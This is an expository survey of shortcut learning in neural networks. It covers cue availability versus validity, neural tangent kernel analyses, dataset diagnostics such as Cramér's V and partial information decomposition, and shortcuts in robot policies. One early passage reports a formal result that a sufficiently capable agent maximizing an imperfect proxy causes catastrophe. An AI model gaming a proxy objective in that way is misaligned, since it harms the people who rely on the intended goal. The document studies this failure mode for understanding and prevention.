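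With heavy-tailed errors, optimization can do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) had already shown, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, that the tail of the error determines whether over-optimizing a measure is merely useless or harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. The goal averages 1 overall, but with one choice of parameters, their formula puts the average at about 0.01 among cases in which the proxy exceeds 10. In this example the goal falls faster when the error's tail is somewhat lighter, so predicting the damage requires knowing how the errors relate to the goal as well as how heavy their tail is.

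Whether a proxy keeps tracking the goal also depends on how hard the model optimizes it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within its formal model, that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe by maximizing an imperfect proxy, unless the designers specify the proxy in astronomical detail. But even a crude proxy can improve on the status quo if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. A proxy that worked well for a weaker model may therefore fail for a stronger one, even in the same environment.

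## Predicting which cue a neural network will rely on

Unlike take-the-best, which checks cues in order of validity, a neural network may rely on a less valid cue because that cue is more available, meaning easier to extract from the input. In Waterbirds, the bird predicts the label better than the background does, yet after one pass through the training data, Sagawa and colleagues' network behaved almost as if it used only the background. A forecaster therefore needs to know each cue's availability as well as its validity.

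*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) uses "availability" to mean whatever makes a model more likely to use a cue than the statistics of the training data would suggest. Availability can't help predict whether a network will use a cue if the only way to measure it is to see whether the network did. The researchers therefore set availability by hand in their main experiments.

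### An experiment with two cues

Each case in their artificial data belongs to one of two classes, +1 or −1, and has two hidden values, a shortcut cue z_s and a core cue z_c. Both cues are normally distributed within a class, with a variance of 1 and a mean of +μ in class +1 and −μ in class −1. The best guess at the class from one cue alone is therefore that cue's sign. A cue's validity is the proportion of these guesses that are right, and it depends on μ. A μ of 1.28 gives a validity of 90%, and 1.04 gives 85%. The core cue's validity was always 90%, and the shortcut's was never higher. The two cues had a correlation of 0.6 within each class.

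The network never receives these two values directly. Its input is a list of 100 numbers, which the researchers produced by multiplying each cue by its own random direction and adding the results. They could change a cue's availability at this stage without changing its validity, in two ways:

- *Amplification* multiplies a cue's contribution to the input by a constant, much as a feature might cover more of an image or vary over a wider range.
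- *Nesting* passes a cue's contribution through one or more layers of a random network. The information is still there, but the learner has to undo more layers to recover it.

Each network trained on 3,200 cases, split evenly between the classes. The researchers then tested it on 900 probe cases that covered a grid of combinations of the two cues, including many in which the cues disagreed. If the network gives both answers equally often and agrees with each cue at least half the time, their measure of reliance simplifies to

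reliance = 2 × (share of answers matching the shortcut − share matching the core cue)

A network's reliance score ranges from −1 if it uses only the core cue to 1 if it uses only the shortcut. Its *shortcut bias* is this score minus that of the optimal classifier for the same data.

The subtraction is necessary because giving the shortcut some weight is often right. When the shortcut has a validity of 85% and the core cue has a validity of 90%, their optimal weights are in a ratio of about 2 to 5, which corresponds to a reliance of −0.67. At a shortcut validity of 78%, the shortcut's optimal weight falls to zero because it adds no information about the class beyond what the core cue provides.

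When the two cues were equally valid, the networks preferred the more available one. When the shortcut's availability was amplified enough, they were biased towards it even when it was less valid. Hermann and colleagues conclude that availability can override validity. But a network with a positive bias can still rely more on the core cue. The paper reports a bias of 0.53 for one illustrative network. Where the optimal reliance is −0.67, a network with that bias would rely slightly more on the core cue than on the shortcut.

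Training accuracy is a poor way to detect such a bias. With validities of 85% and 90%, the best combination of the two cues is right 90.7% of the time, so a network that used only the shortcut would lose less than six percentage points of accuracy.

The network's design also affected its bias toward the shortcut. When the shortcut was 85% valid and amplified 64 times as much as the core cue, adding layers increased the bias. Networks with nonlinear units (ReLU or tanh) were more biased than linear ones, which showed little bias, and a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce the effect. Nesting the core cue more deeply than the shortcut also increased the bias.

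### Object size and image backgrounds

Hermann and colleagues next put the two cues into pictures of a circle and a square. The circle's colour depended on the shortcut cue and the square's colour on the core cue. They trained ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, on these pictures. When the cues were equally valid, the network's bias towards the circle grew with the circle's size relative to the square. When the circle was four times as large, the bias remained even if the circle was less valid. Backgrounds usually fill more of a photograph than the object in front of them, so size may partly explain why networks rely on backgrounds.

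To test this on Waterbirds, the researchers held the bird's validity at 99% and varied the background's validity. As the background became more valid, accuracy rose sharply on images where it matched the bird and fell sharply on images where it did not. An optimal classifier's accuracy would have changed much less. They found the same pattern in photographs of celebrities, where the task was to predict the label "attractive" and smiling was the other cue.

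They attribute the difference to the background's greater availability, but the network also had a harder task than the optimal classifier. The classifier combines two known labels, while the network had to learn what the birds look like from about 1,200 photographs. Some of the network's extra reliance on the background could be a reasonable response to uncertainty about the bird.

A further experiment gives more direct evidence because it changed availability while holding validity fixed. The researchers enlarged the birds, removed patches of background, turned the background grey, blurred it or added noise. Networks generally relied more on the bird when the background was less available. Similar changes also affected a larger network that had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and needed only a new final layer.

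### Earlier work on simplicity bias

Researchers had noticed such preferences before and often attributed them to *simplicity bias*, a tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions. In 2020, Hermann and Lampinen found that when two image features are equally valid, a network usually favours the one that a linear classifier could read more easily from the untrained network. They also found that some networks relied more on a less valid feature that was linearly related to the label than on a more valid one that was nonlinearly related. Work on language models uses the related term *extractability* for how easily a feature can be read from a model's internal representations.

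In 2021, Pezeshki and colleagues described how a network can reduce its training loss while learning only some of the valid features. Their measure of a feature's strength combined validity with availability. Hermann and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the two.

### The neural tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel helps explain why networks learn some cues first. A training step that corrects the answer for one image also changes the answers for others. The kernel, K, measures how strongly each pair of images is linked in this way. Its entry K_ij is the dot product of two gradients, which describe how the network's outputs for images i and j respond to small changes in its parameters. In extremely wide networks, K stays almost constant during training, so researchers can calculate the course of learning.

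Any assignment of values to the training images, such as +1 for water backgrounds and −1 for land, is a pattern that the network could learn. The eigenvectors of K are patterns that the network learns independently of one another, each at its own speed. If the training loss is the squared error, the fraction of the error that remains along an eigenvector after time t is

e^(−ηλt)

where η is the learning rate and λ is the eigenvalue. For example, take two patterns with eigenvalues of 1.4 and 0.6. When only 5% of the error remains along the first, 28% remains along the second. A network therefore learns a cue early if the cue lines up with the eigenvectors that have the largest eigenvalues.

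Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show why shortcuts often do. They analyse a linear network trained on data that form clusters, such as photographs of waterbirds on water. In the simplest case, the cluster means are at right angles to one another and every cluster has the same variance σ² in each direction. If a cluster contains a share π of the data and its mean has length m, its eigenvalue is σ² + πm². Its direction has this weight in the fully trained network:

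πm / (σ² + πm²)

Suppose two clusters with matching backgrounds each hold 47.5% of the images, two with mismatched backgrounds each hold 2.5%, and m is 1. With σ² = 0.1, the network learns the large clusters 4.6 times as fast as the small ones, and their final weights are 0.83 and 0.20. With σ² = 0.001, it learns the large clusters 18 times as fast, but the final weights are nearly equal, at 1.00 and 0.96. So the large clusters' early advantage lasts only if images within a cluster vary enough.

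This result is consistent with the finding that linear networks have little shortcut bias. The network in this analysis converges to the best linear classifier for its training data. It can rely heavily on the shortcut and still have no bias in the sense of Hermann and colleagues, because that reliance is optimal for the training data. If the shortcut stops being predictive after deployment, the harm is the same whether the reliance came from the data or from the network's bias, so a forecaster has to predict total reliance.

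Hermann and colleagues also used the kernel to study how validity trades off against availability. For a simplified ReLU network with one hidden layer, they proved that the output is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product of amplification and μ. To outweigh a 90% valid cue, an 85% valid cue would need 1.24 times the amplification, and a 60% valid cue would need about five times. These numbers are not reliable thresholds for real networks, because the proof assumes small variances and approximates the kernel, and the difference between the two cues appears only in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure.

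Changing the loss function may not remove the preference for the shortcut. Lim and colleagues show that a linear network can still favour the shortcut when a strong penalty on large outputs stops it from pushing its outputs for the two classes as far apart as possible. Some earlier work had attributed shortcut learning mainly to the usual loss, which rewards this separation.

### A score for availability

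The kernel also makes it possible to measure a cue's availability in real data. Let g be the list of labels, +1 or −1, that a rule based only on the cue would give to a sample of training images. Lim and colleagues define the score as

A = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² × ‖K‖)

where ‖g‖² is the sum of the squared entries of g, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K. The score is high when the kernel strongly links images to which the cue gives the same label.

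The score changed as expected in several tests. On images of handwritten digits where the shortcut was a small patch in the corner, the shortcut's score rose as the patch grew from one pixel to 7 × 7. When the task was to tell cats from dogs and the shortcut was the animal's colour, colour scored higher than the correct label in a network that started from random parameters, but lower in one that had already learned from ImageNet, which contains many cats and dogs. The network's predictions changed accordingly. Availability therefore depends on the network's starting parameters as well as on the images.

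The shortcut's score also rises as the shortcut becomes more correlated with the correct label, so the score does not separate availability from validity. This makes it harder to use. Suppose, for example, the kernel value for a pair of images is 0.2 if they show the same kind of bird, plus 0.6 if they have the same kind of background. Half of the birds are waterbirds.

| Images where bird and background match | Background's score | Bird's score |
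|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| 95% | 0.69 | 0.62 |

The background is equally easy to extract in every row, but the gap between the two labels' scores shrinks from 0.39 to 0.07 as the labels become more alike. The score separates the cues least well when the training data hardly distinguish them, which is also when a forecaster most needs it.

Lim and colleagues measured only small gaps on photographs, between 0.015 and 0.026. On Waterbirds with the usual loss, the gap was 0.015, less than its reported uncertainty of 0.045. They also chose the shortcut label after looking at the network's predictions on test images. For Waterbirds, this label was "waterbird" for a waterbird on water and "landbird" for everything else, which agrees with the correct label on 98.7% of the training images. The score is therefore consistent with what the network learned, but it did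 not predict this in advance.

The score can fail when there are several shortcuts. Lim and colleagues shrank the birds in Waterbirds by 40% and trained a network from random parameters. The network first learned to call every bird a landbird, an additional shortcut that was right for 78% of the training images. The background's score stayed below the correct label's, yet the network's test predictions ended up closer to the background than to the correct label. Lim and colleagues suspect that the background eventually had more influence because its validity was 95%.

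### Training as an evolutionary game

The kernel analysis usually treats K as fixed, but in real networks K changes during training. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, model this change as a game in which the training cases are the players. Each case's strategy is to push the parameters either towards a part of the network that reads the core cue or towards a part that reads the shortcut. The payoff is the drop in that case's loss after an update. Strategies with higher payoffs spread, and a few cases switch at random. A case's payoff is highest when the other cases push in the same direction, so either strategy can persist once it is common.

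In this model, which strategy wins depends on how much data each update uses. If every update uses the whole dataset, all cases eventually end up using the shortcut. If each update uses a small random batch, cases with the core strategy sometimes land in the same batch and do well together, and under the model's conditions they take over the population.

Li and colleagues tested these ideas on handwritten digits whose colour matched the label 90% of the time. Colour accounted for 25% of the variance in the pixels and the digit's class for 17%, and the network learned colour first. Smaller batches reduced the bias toward the colour shortcut, while noise in the images increased it, even though the noise contained no information about the label. Test accuracy was 97.1% with full-batch training and 98.1% with batches of 128, but the test images resembled the training data, so the difference is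 weak evidence about which cue the networks used.

Small batches do not prevent shortcut learning in general. Hermann and colleagues used batches of 64 for their default network and still found a strong bias. Li and colleagues give two reasons why a network may not end up using the core strategy in practice. First, the network can reduce its loss by memorizing noise, which shrinks the core strategy's advantage. Second, a lead the shortcut gains early in training is hard to reverse.

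The model also assumes that separate parts of the network read the two cues. As evidence, Li and colleagues retrained the last layer of a small network with a penalty that favours using few neurons. Three of the 32 neurons were enough to read the digit, and a different one was enough to read the colour. It is unclear whether this applies to larger networks. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) trained copies of image classifiers in which some blocks of layers learned from data with a shortcut and others from data without one. No single block accounted for the whole loss of accuracy from the shortcut. Early layers contributed mostly by encoding the shortcut, and later layers by losing information about the core cue. Separate pathways could still run through all the layers. But the pattern differed considerably between datasets and architectures,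 so a forecaster should be cautious about applying a result from one network to another.

### Networks that learn rules based on validity

Under other conditions, networks do learn rules much like those in research on heuristics. In *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022) trained recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, on many small decision tasks. In each task, the network repeatedly had to choose the better of two options described by several numerical attributes, and learned after each choice whether it was right. The importance of the attributes changed from task to task, so the network had to learn a method for working out suitable weights, which is called *meta-learning*. The researchers also penalized networks that took more bits to describe.

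The rule that emerged depended on what the network could know about the attributes in advance:

| Known in advance | Rule that the network learned |
|---|---|
| Order of importance | Decide on the most important attribute |
| Direction of each attribute | Weight all attributes equally |
| Neither | Give each attribute its own weight |

Binz and colleagues then ran three experiments with people, most of whom used a simple rule in the conditions where the model predicted it.

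In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) replaced the hand-made tasks with about 7,000 realistic ones per condition, generated by a language model. They used the Gini coefficient, which is zero for equal weights, to measure how unequal the resulting weights were. It was 0.34 when the attributes came in order of importance, 0.07 when they all pointed in the same direction, and 0.18 when the tasks had neither property. The ranking of the three conditions matches the earlier result, but the network trained on ordered attributes did not ignore the less important ones. With four attributes, the coefficient would be 0.75 for a rule that used only one and 0.38 for weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1.

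A penalty for complexity can also make a network ignore a useful cue completely. In *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024) paired a flexible network with a second one that had to imitate it under such a penalty. In a navigation task, a signal showed which of two goals was currently correct, and one goal was correct more often than the other. The second network learned to ignore the signal and always went to the more common goal.

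The network in Binz and colleagues' study had two advantages over a classifier trained on one set of photographs. It received the attributes as a short list of separate numbers, so none was much harder to extract than another. It was also trained on many tasks in which different attributes mattered, which rewarded it for learning to judge their importance.

People sometimes settle on one cue too. *Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions* discusses an experiment by Bergert and Nosofsky in which people learned to judge how poisonous insects were from examples where take-the-best and a weighted rule always agreed. It reports that most participants ended up relying on a single cue, usually the most valid one. A network trained on examples like these may instead rely on the most available cue.

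### Applying research on heuristics to networks

The formulas for environments carry over to networks, but the assumption that the learner puts the most valid cue first does not.

The order in which cues are checked matters most when the cues are unequal. Hogarth and Karelaia found that, in such tasks, take-the-best lost its advantage over the average participant if it checked the cues in random order. A network's order reflects both validity and availability, so it could be better or worse than a random one. Availability depends on the input format, the architecture and any earlier training, all of which may be unrelated to how well a cue predicts the goal.

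Networks also have no rule for when to stop adding cues, so they can continue to learn the core cue after the shortcut, as long as some error remains to drive the learning. In Waterbirds, for example, the network came to rely on the bird much more after the first pass through the data. A ranking of cues therefore predicts what a network learns first better than it predicts the network's final weights.

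### Ranking the candidate cues

A forecaster can rank the cues before the main training run as follows.

1. **List the candidates.** Include the core cue, any likely shortcuts, combinations such as "waterbird on water", and the blanket answer that every case belongs to the most common class. Scores that rate a whole dataset for spurious correlations can suggest others. For each candidate, write down the label it would give to every training case.

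2. **Measure validity and redundancy.** Calculate how often each candidate's label is correct and how often the candidates agree with one another. Then fit a simple classifier to the candidates' labels to find out how much weight each deserves on the training data alone. A network may rely on a shortcut with a large weight here even if it has no shortcut bias.

3. **Measure availability.** Use the architecture and starting parameters planned for the real training run, since earlier training can reverse the ranking. Compute the kernel score on a sample in which the cues are uncorrelated, because correlation pulls the scores together. With 56 images from each combination of bird and background, for instance, Waterbirds provides a balanced sample of 224. Repeat this with several samples, as the scores vary from one to another. If the kernel is too expensive to compute, test how well a linear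 classifier can read each cue from the network before training.

4. **Combine the rankings.** If one cue is both the most valid and the most available, predict that the network will rely on it. If a shortcut is slightly less valid than the core cue but much more available, predict that the network will learn the shortcut first and may continue to depend on it, especially if the network is deep and starts from random parameters. If the shortcut is much less valid and only slightly more available, the ranking is uncertain, because no one has established a general rate of exchange between the two properties.

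5. **Check the leading shortcut.** Make it less available without changing its validity, for example by turning the background grey, and train a small version of the network on both sets of images. If reliance on the shortcut falls, its availability was part of the reason for using it. Then look at the remaining candidates again, since a strong shortcut can hide a weaker one that the network learns later.

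## Measuring a dataset for warning signs before training

A ranking of candidate cues leaves out any cue that nobody has thought of. In photographs, these include traces that people cannot see. JPEG compression, for example, leaves faint patterns in the pixels that depend on the compression settings. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, found that such traces correlate with what the images show, and that networks learn to use them.

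### Finding cues that nobody suspects

Their check needs two labels for each image: its class and its JPEG settings. A statistic called Cramér's V then measures how strongly the two go together:

V = √(χ² / (n × (m − 1)))

Here n is the number of images, m is the number of classes or the number of settings, whichever is smaller, and χ² measures how far the counts for each combination differ from the counts expected if class and setting were independent. V is 0 if the two labels are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. V was 0.047 in ImageNet-1k, the version with 1,000 classes, and 0.067 in the much larger ImageNet-21k. V was 0.87 between bird and background in the Waterbirds training images.

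Values as small as ImageNet's are hard to interpret, partly because chance produces some association in any sample. If the labels were unrelated, V would still be about 0.028 for ImageNet-1k, which has about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, and about 0.039 for ImageNet-21k, which has about 14 million images in some 21,800 classes. The standard formula does not correct for chance. With that correction, the values are roughly 0.038 for ImageNet-1k and 0.054 for ImageNet-21k, so ImageNet-21k still has the stronger association. A forecaster can estimate the chance level for any dataset by shuffling the labels and recalculating V.

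Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k were consistently more sensitive to JPEG settings than those pretrained on ImageNet-1k. The two datasets differ in many other ways, so a controlled experiment is better evidence. Stojnić and colleagues assigned one of 22 combinations of JPEG settings to each class in ImageNet-1k. They recompressed a chosen share of the images with their class's settings and the rest with random ones. The larger this share, the more the settings interfered with the trained network's recognition of objects. Strong associations between class and settings lowered accuracy on the original test images but raised it on test images recompressed in the same way as the training images, so an ordinary test set, which shares the training set's associations, would have hidden the problem.

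The networks' internal features also came to contain more information about resizing, camera make and aperture, although the researchers had changed only the JPEG settings. So a link between the label and one kind of trace can make a network sensitive to other kinds.

Data without classes must first be sorted into groups. Re-LAION-2B, a collection of captioned images from the web, includes about 40 million images whose files record the camera settings. The researchers sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and found, for example, that football pictures tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. In a random sample, V between topic and camera settings was 0.255. Networks trained on a subset with a V of 0.396 were more sensitive to the camera settings, and those trained on a subset with a V of 0.166 tended to be less sensitive.

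A forecaster can run the same check on anything that the files record, such as source, date, length or format, but the check cannot detect a cue that nobody recorded. *Mutual information* measures the average amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes/no question with two equally likely answers. In the Waterbirds training images, the background supplies 0.54 of the 0.78 bits needed to determine the kind of bird. However, a strong association does not show whether a cue is a shortcut. In a dataset of actors expressing emotions, *FiLoRA* (2026) found that facial expressions and superficial visual features had similar mutual information with the emotion label.

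Someone therefore has to judge what each cue means. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) gives this job to a language model, which decides whether a feature reflects an item's quality or how the item was captured or selected. One of its datasets compares comedy sketches that aired with sketches that producers cut. Because the two groups' transcripts came from different sources, the researchers transcribed all the sketches again with one speech recognition system. Other features are harder to remove safely. A longer story may also be better, so subtracting the effect of length removes some real differences in quality.

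### Predicting the label from a fragment

A *partial-input probe* is a simple classifier that receives only a fragment of each case, such as its metadata. If the probe predicts the label well from a fragment that should not be enough to determine it, the dataset probably contains a shortcut. In natural language inference, for example, the task is to judge whether a second sentence follows from a first, but classifiers that received only the second sentence did substantially better than chance.

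*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) applied the idea to a widely used collection of fake and genuine news. Its 21,417 genuine articles all come from the news agency Reuters, and its 23,481 fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Published classifiers often have F1 scores above 0.98 on this collection. F1 combines the share of fake articles that a classifier detects with the share of its "fake" labels that are correct.

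| What the classifier had to work with | F1 |
|---|---|
| Subject field only, no text | 1.000 |
| Articles before cleaning | 0.9935 |
| Articles without metadata, agency name or duplicates | 0.9814 |
| Only 543 labelled articles to learn from | 0.933 |
| Articles without the 1,000 most heavily weighted words | 0.926 |

The genuine articles have two subject labels and the fake ones have six others, so the subject field alone is enough to tell them apart. The word "Reuters" appears in 99.21% of the genuine articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, so a rule that only looks for that word would be right about 99.6% of the time. In a simple random split, about 19% of the test articles also appear word for word in the training data.

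The perfect score from the subject field matters less than the scores after cleaning, because a classifier that receives only the text cannot use that field. Removing the obvious giveaways barely changed the scores, which suggests that the classifier could rely on many small differences in editorial style. The classifier also learned a lot from only 543 articles, which suggests that the signal is shallow, since judging whether a story is true usually requires outside evidence.

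Tests of trained classifiers supported this forecast. Verma tried three of them on LIAR, a separate collection of fact-checked claims, and they ranked false claims above true ones barely more often than chance (0.54 to 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing). LIAR's claims are much shorter than news articles, which may explain part of the failure. Within the original collection, a change of topic reduced the linear classifier's average precision, a measure of ranking, by 5.2 points. DistilBERT, a pretrained language model, did better on familiar topics but lost 12.9 points on new ones. A change of time period did almost no harm. The probes identified a real weakness in the collection, but they could not have shown which of these shifts would expose it.

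A high score can also be harmless, because the fragment may contain part of the core cue, as when a headline makes an obviously false claim. A low score is only weak evidence that the dataset is free of problems. A fragment that is useless alone may be informative when combined with the rest of the input, and a simple probe may fail to extract a cue that a large network can use.

### Whether the shortcut adds anything to the core cue

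A cue that predicts the label well by itself may still add no information to the core feature. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, therefore define a spurious feature as one that, during training but not deployment, carries information about the target that the core feature lacks.

Tanaka and colleagues study models that choose an optimization algorithm for a problem from measured features of that problem. Some algorithms use only the order of the values they find, so stretching the scale of those values changes the features without changing how the algorithms perform. A model that relies on the scale will then make worse predictions. Tanaka and colleagues detect this by stretching the test problems after training. A forecaster cannot use this method before training because it requires a trained model.

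The training half of their definition, however, suggests a check that doesn't require a finished model. The forecaster fits one simple model to the core cue alone and another to the core cue and the shortcut together, then compares their predictions on held-out cases. If the second predicts better, the shortcut adds information. Checking the deployment half requires data from deployment, or an argument about why the shortcut correlated with the goal in training.

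Whether a cue counts as spurious by this definition depends heavily on how the forecaster measures the core cue. In Waterbirds, the background adds nothing to a correct record of each bird's species, so measured against that record it is not spurious. But it can add a great deal to an imperfect reading of the photograph, which is all a network has early in training.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

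The check also combines two ways a shortcut can add information. It may contain something the core cue lacks, or it may make the core cue easier to interpret. *Partial information decomposition*, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010, separates the two. In *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) explain the idea with two letters. If both contain the same message, their information is *redundant*. If one contains an encrypted message and the other the key, neither reveals anything alone, and their information is *synergistic*. Information that only one letter contains is *unique*.

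A coin-toss example adapted from *Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Hamman and colleagues, 2024) contains all three. The target Y is the result of three fair tosses. A fourth toss serves as a key. If it lands heads, someone reverses the recorded result of the third toss.

| Toss | Source A | Source B | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|---|
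| First | the result | nothing | 1 bit unique to A |
| Second | the result | the result | 1 bit redundant |
| Third | the result, possibly reversed | the key | 1 bit synergistic |

In general, the total information that two sources provide about a target is the sum of four parts:

I(Y; A, B) = unique to A + unique to B + redundant + synergistic

The information in A alone is its unique part plus the redundant part, and likewise for B. The three equations have four unknowns, so the method also needs a definition of one of the parts. Researchers have proposed at least 19 approaches, and Liardi and colleagues report no consensus on which is best. Some of the properties researchers wanted from such a definition are incompatible.

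Halder and colleagues use a definition from 2014. For a shortcut B and a core cue F,

unique to B = the smallest value of I_Q(Y; B | F)

where I_Q(Y; B | F) is the information that B adds about Y once F is known. The minimum covers every imaginable dataset Q in which B and F each have the same relation to Y as in the real one, but may have any relation to each other. It is zero exactly when one could imitate the shortcut using only the core cue. That means there is some procedure, possibly involving chance, that turns the core cue into a signal with the same relation to the label as the shortcut.

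Suppose that the two labels are equally common, the shortcut is right 95% of the time, and the two cues make their errors independently. The amounts, in bits, then depend on how accurately someone can read the core cue:

| Core cue right | Shortcut adds | Unique to shortcut | Synergistic | Redundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| 99% | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
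| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |

The second column is what the check from the previous section measures, and it equals the sum of the next two. When the core cue is right 99% of the time, reversing it at random in about 4% of cases produces a signal as good as the shortcut, so the shortcut provides no unique information. The shortcut still adds 0.04 bits because agreement between the two cues makes an answer more certain.

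For yes/no cues like these, unique information is the difference between the information in the two cues, or zero if the core cue is the better one. The definition allows any relation between the cues, so the score does not depend on how often they agree. Two datasets with the same cue validities but very different redundancy would therefore get the same score.

### Scoring Waterbirds and other datasets

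Halder and colleagues propose the shortcut's unique information as a measure of how misleading a dataset is. To calculate it for images, they first separate each object from its background. An autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, then sorts the objects and the backgrounds into separate sets of clusters. They count how often each pair of object and background clusters occurs with each label, and calculate the four kinds of information from these counts. They then fine-tune a pretrained image classifier, ResNet-50, on the same data to see whether its worst-group accuracy matches the score.

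Besides Waterbirds, the experiments used two versions of Dominoes, in which each image shows a handwritten digit above a car or truck. The task is to identify the vehicle, and the digit is the shortcut. The "mixed" versions join half of one background to half of another so that the background no longer indicates the label.

| Dataset | Version | Unique to shortcut (bits) | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
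| Waterbirds | Unbalanced | 0.167 | 30% |
| Waterbirds | Balanced | 0.0001 | 87% |
| Waterbirds | Mixed | below 0.0001 | 93% |
| Dominoes 1.0 | Unbalanced | 0.173 | 91% |
| Dominoes 1.0 | Balanced | 0.0002 | 91% |
| Dominoes 2.0 | Unbalanced | 0.562 | 80% |
| Dominoes 2.0 | Balanced | 0.246 | 87% |
| Dominoes 2.0 | Mixed | below 0.0001 | 87% |

For Waterbirds, the score fell as worst-group accuracy rose. But balancing removes the link between bird and background, so the score has to fall to about zero, and Cramér's V would have fallen too.

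The score is less useful for comparing different datasets. Unbalanced Waterbirds and unbalanced Dominoes 1.0 have almost the same score, but worst-group accuracy is 30% on Waterbirds and 91% on Dominoes 1.0. Unbalanced Dominoes 2.0 scores more than three times as high as Waterbirds, yet its worst-group accuracy is still 80%. Vehicles may have been easier than birds for the pretrained network to recognize. Accuracy on the same dataset also depends on the training method, since Sagawa and colleagues' standard network reached 60% on the worst group of Waterbirds.

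The Dominoes 2.0 scores also look wrong. In the training counts that Halder and colleagues list, digit and vehicle match in 77% of the images, so the digit carries only about 0.25 bits of information about the vehicle. By their own theorem, a cue's unique information cannot exceed its total information, so a score of 0.562 is impossible. The score for the balanced version should be close to zero, as it is for Dominoes 1.0. The comparison between Waterbirds and Dominoes 1.0 does not have this problem, so it is better evidence that the score does not rank datasets.

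The scores depend as much on the clusters as on the data. In unbalanced Waterbirds, the clusters of birds retained only 0.006 of the 0.78 bits that the birds carry about the label, while the clusters of backgrounds retained 0.17 of 0.54. If the clusters had captured the species perfectly, the background's unique information would have been zero both before and after balancing. The score of 0.167 may therefore reflect how much more easily an autoencoder sorts backgrounds than birds, which would make it closer to an availability score than its definition suggests. Halder and colleagues acknowledge that small changes in a dataset can greatly affect the values, and that separating core from shortcut features is not always straightforward.

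The method gives a score of zero to any shortcut that is completely redundant with the core cue. In CoinRun, suppose every place in a training level that the agent could head for is labelled by whether going there earns the reward. "Has the coin" and "is at the right-hand end" both predict this label perfectly, so neither has any unique information and the shortcut scores zero. The agents nevertheless learned to go right. A positive score means that the best possible predictor needs the shortcut, but a network may still learn a shortcut that scores zero. When either cue is sufficient, the outcome depends on which one is more available, and a better warning sign is the absence of training cases where the two cues differ.

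Halder, Hamman and colleagues (2025) revised the approach in *Towards Formalizing Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition*. They compared several candidate measures on simple examples and counterexamples, then proposed a new one, which agreed with worst-group accuracy in tests on six datasets. They also use the four parts to distinguish datasets in which the best classifier needs a particular cue from those in which either cue is enough. CoinRun would be of the second kind, and from the large redundant part a forecaster could at least see that the data do not determine which cue the model will learn.

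### Datasets made of separate parts

Many large datasets are collections of smaller ones, and combining them can create shortcuts that none of them contains alone. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes from many laboratories. They told three policies trained on it to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one sub-dataset. All three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can instead, a task found only in another sub-dataset. The policies had apparently chosen the task from the look of the scene and ignored the instruction.

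To explain this, Xing and colleagues consider two sub-datasets of equal size. The task u and an irrelevant factor v, such as the camera's viewpoint, are independent within each. If the sub-datasets share no tasks and no viewpoints, the viewpoint reveals which sub-dataset an episode comes from. This is worth exactly one bit of information about the task. The researchers divide the mutual information by the average entropy of the two factors, where entropy, H, is the number of bits needed to specify a value:

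normalized mutual information = 2 × I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)) = 4 / (C + 4)

C measures the diversity within the sub-datasets by adding up the entropies of task and viewpoint in each one. If each sub-dataset has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the measure is 1. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, C is 8 and the measure falls to 0.33. The viewpoint gives one bit of information about the task in both cases. That bit identifies the task in the first case but only narrows eight tasks down to four in the second, so a policy that used only the viewpoint would usually do the wrong thing even in training.

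If the sub-datasets overlap, the measure cannot exceed

(4 − S) / (C + 4 − S)

where S rises from 0 with no overlap to 4 when both sub-datasets contain exactly the same tasks and viewpoints. With complete overlap, the measure is zero.

Experiments in a robot simulation tested these ideas. Each of two sub-datasets paired one range of viewpoints with one set of object positions, and the tests swapped these pairings. Three kinds of policy generally relied less on the viewpoint when the sub-datasets were more varied or more alike. However, the policy that received no language instructions did not benefit from more varied object positions.

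In one experiment, increasing the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each task its own viewpoint reduced success on the swapped tests to zero. Counting viewpoints would have suggested an improvement, but the normalized mutual information between tasks and viewpoints correctly indicates a problem. It is 0.46 if ten tasks are split evenly between two viewpoints, and 1 if each task has its own.

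An experiment with a real robot arm tested two remedies. The original data showed one object from one viewpoint and a second object from another. People rated, from 0 to 1, how much the policy followed the viewpoint instead of the instruction.

| Training data | Reliance on viewpoint | Success on swapped tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object, seen from both viewpoints | 0 | 75% |
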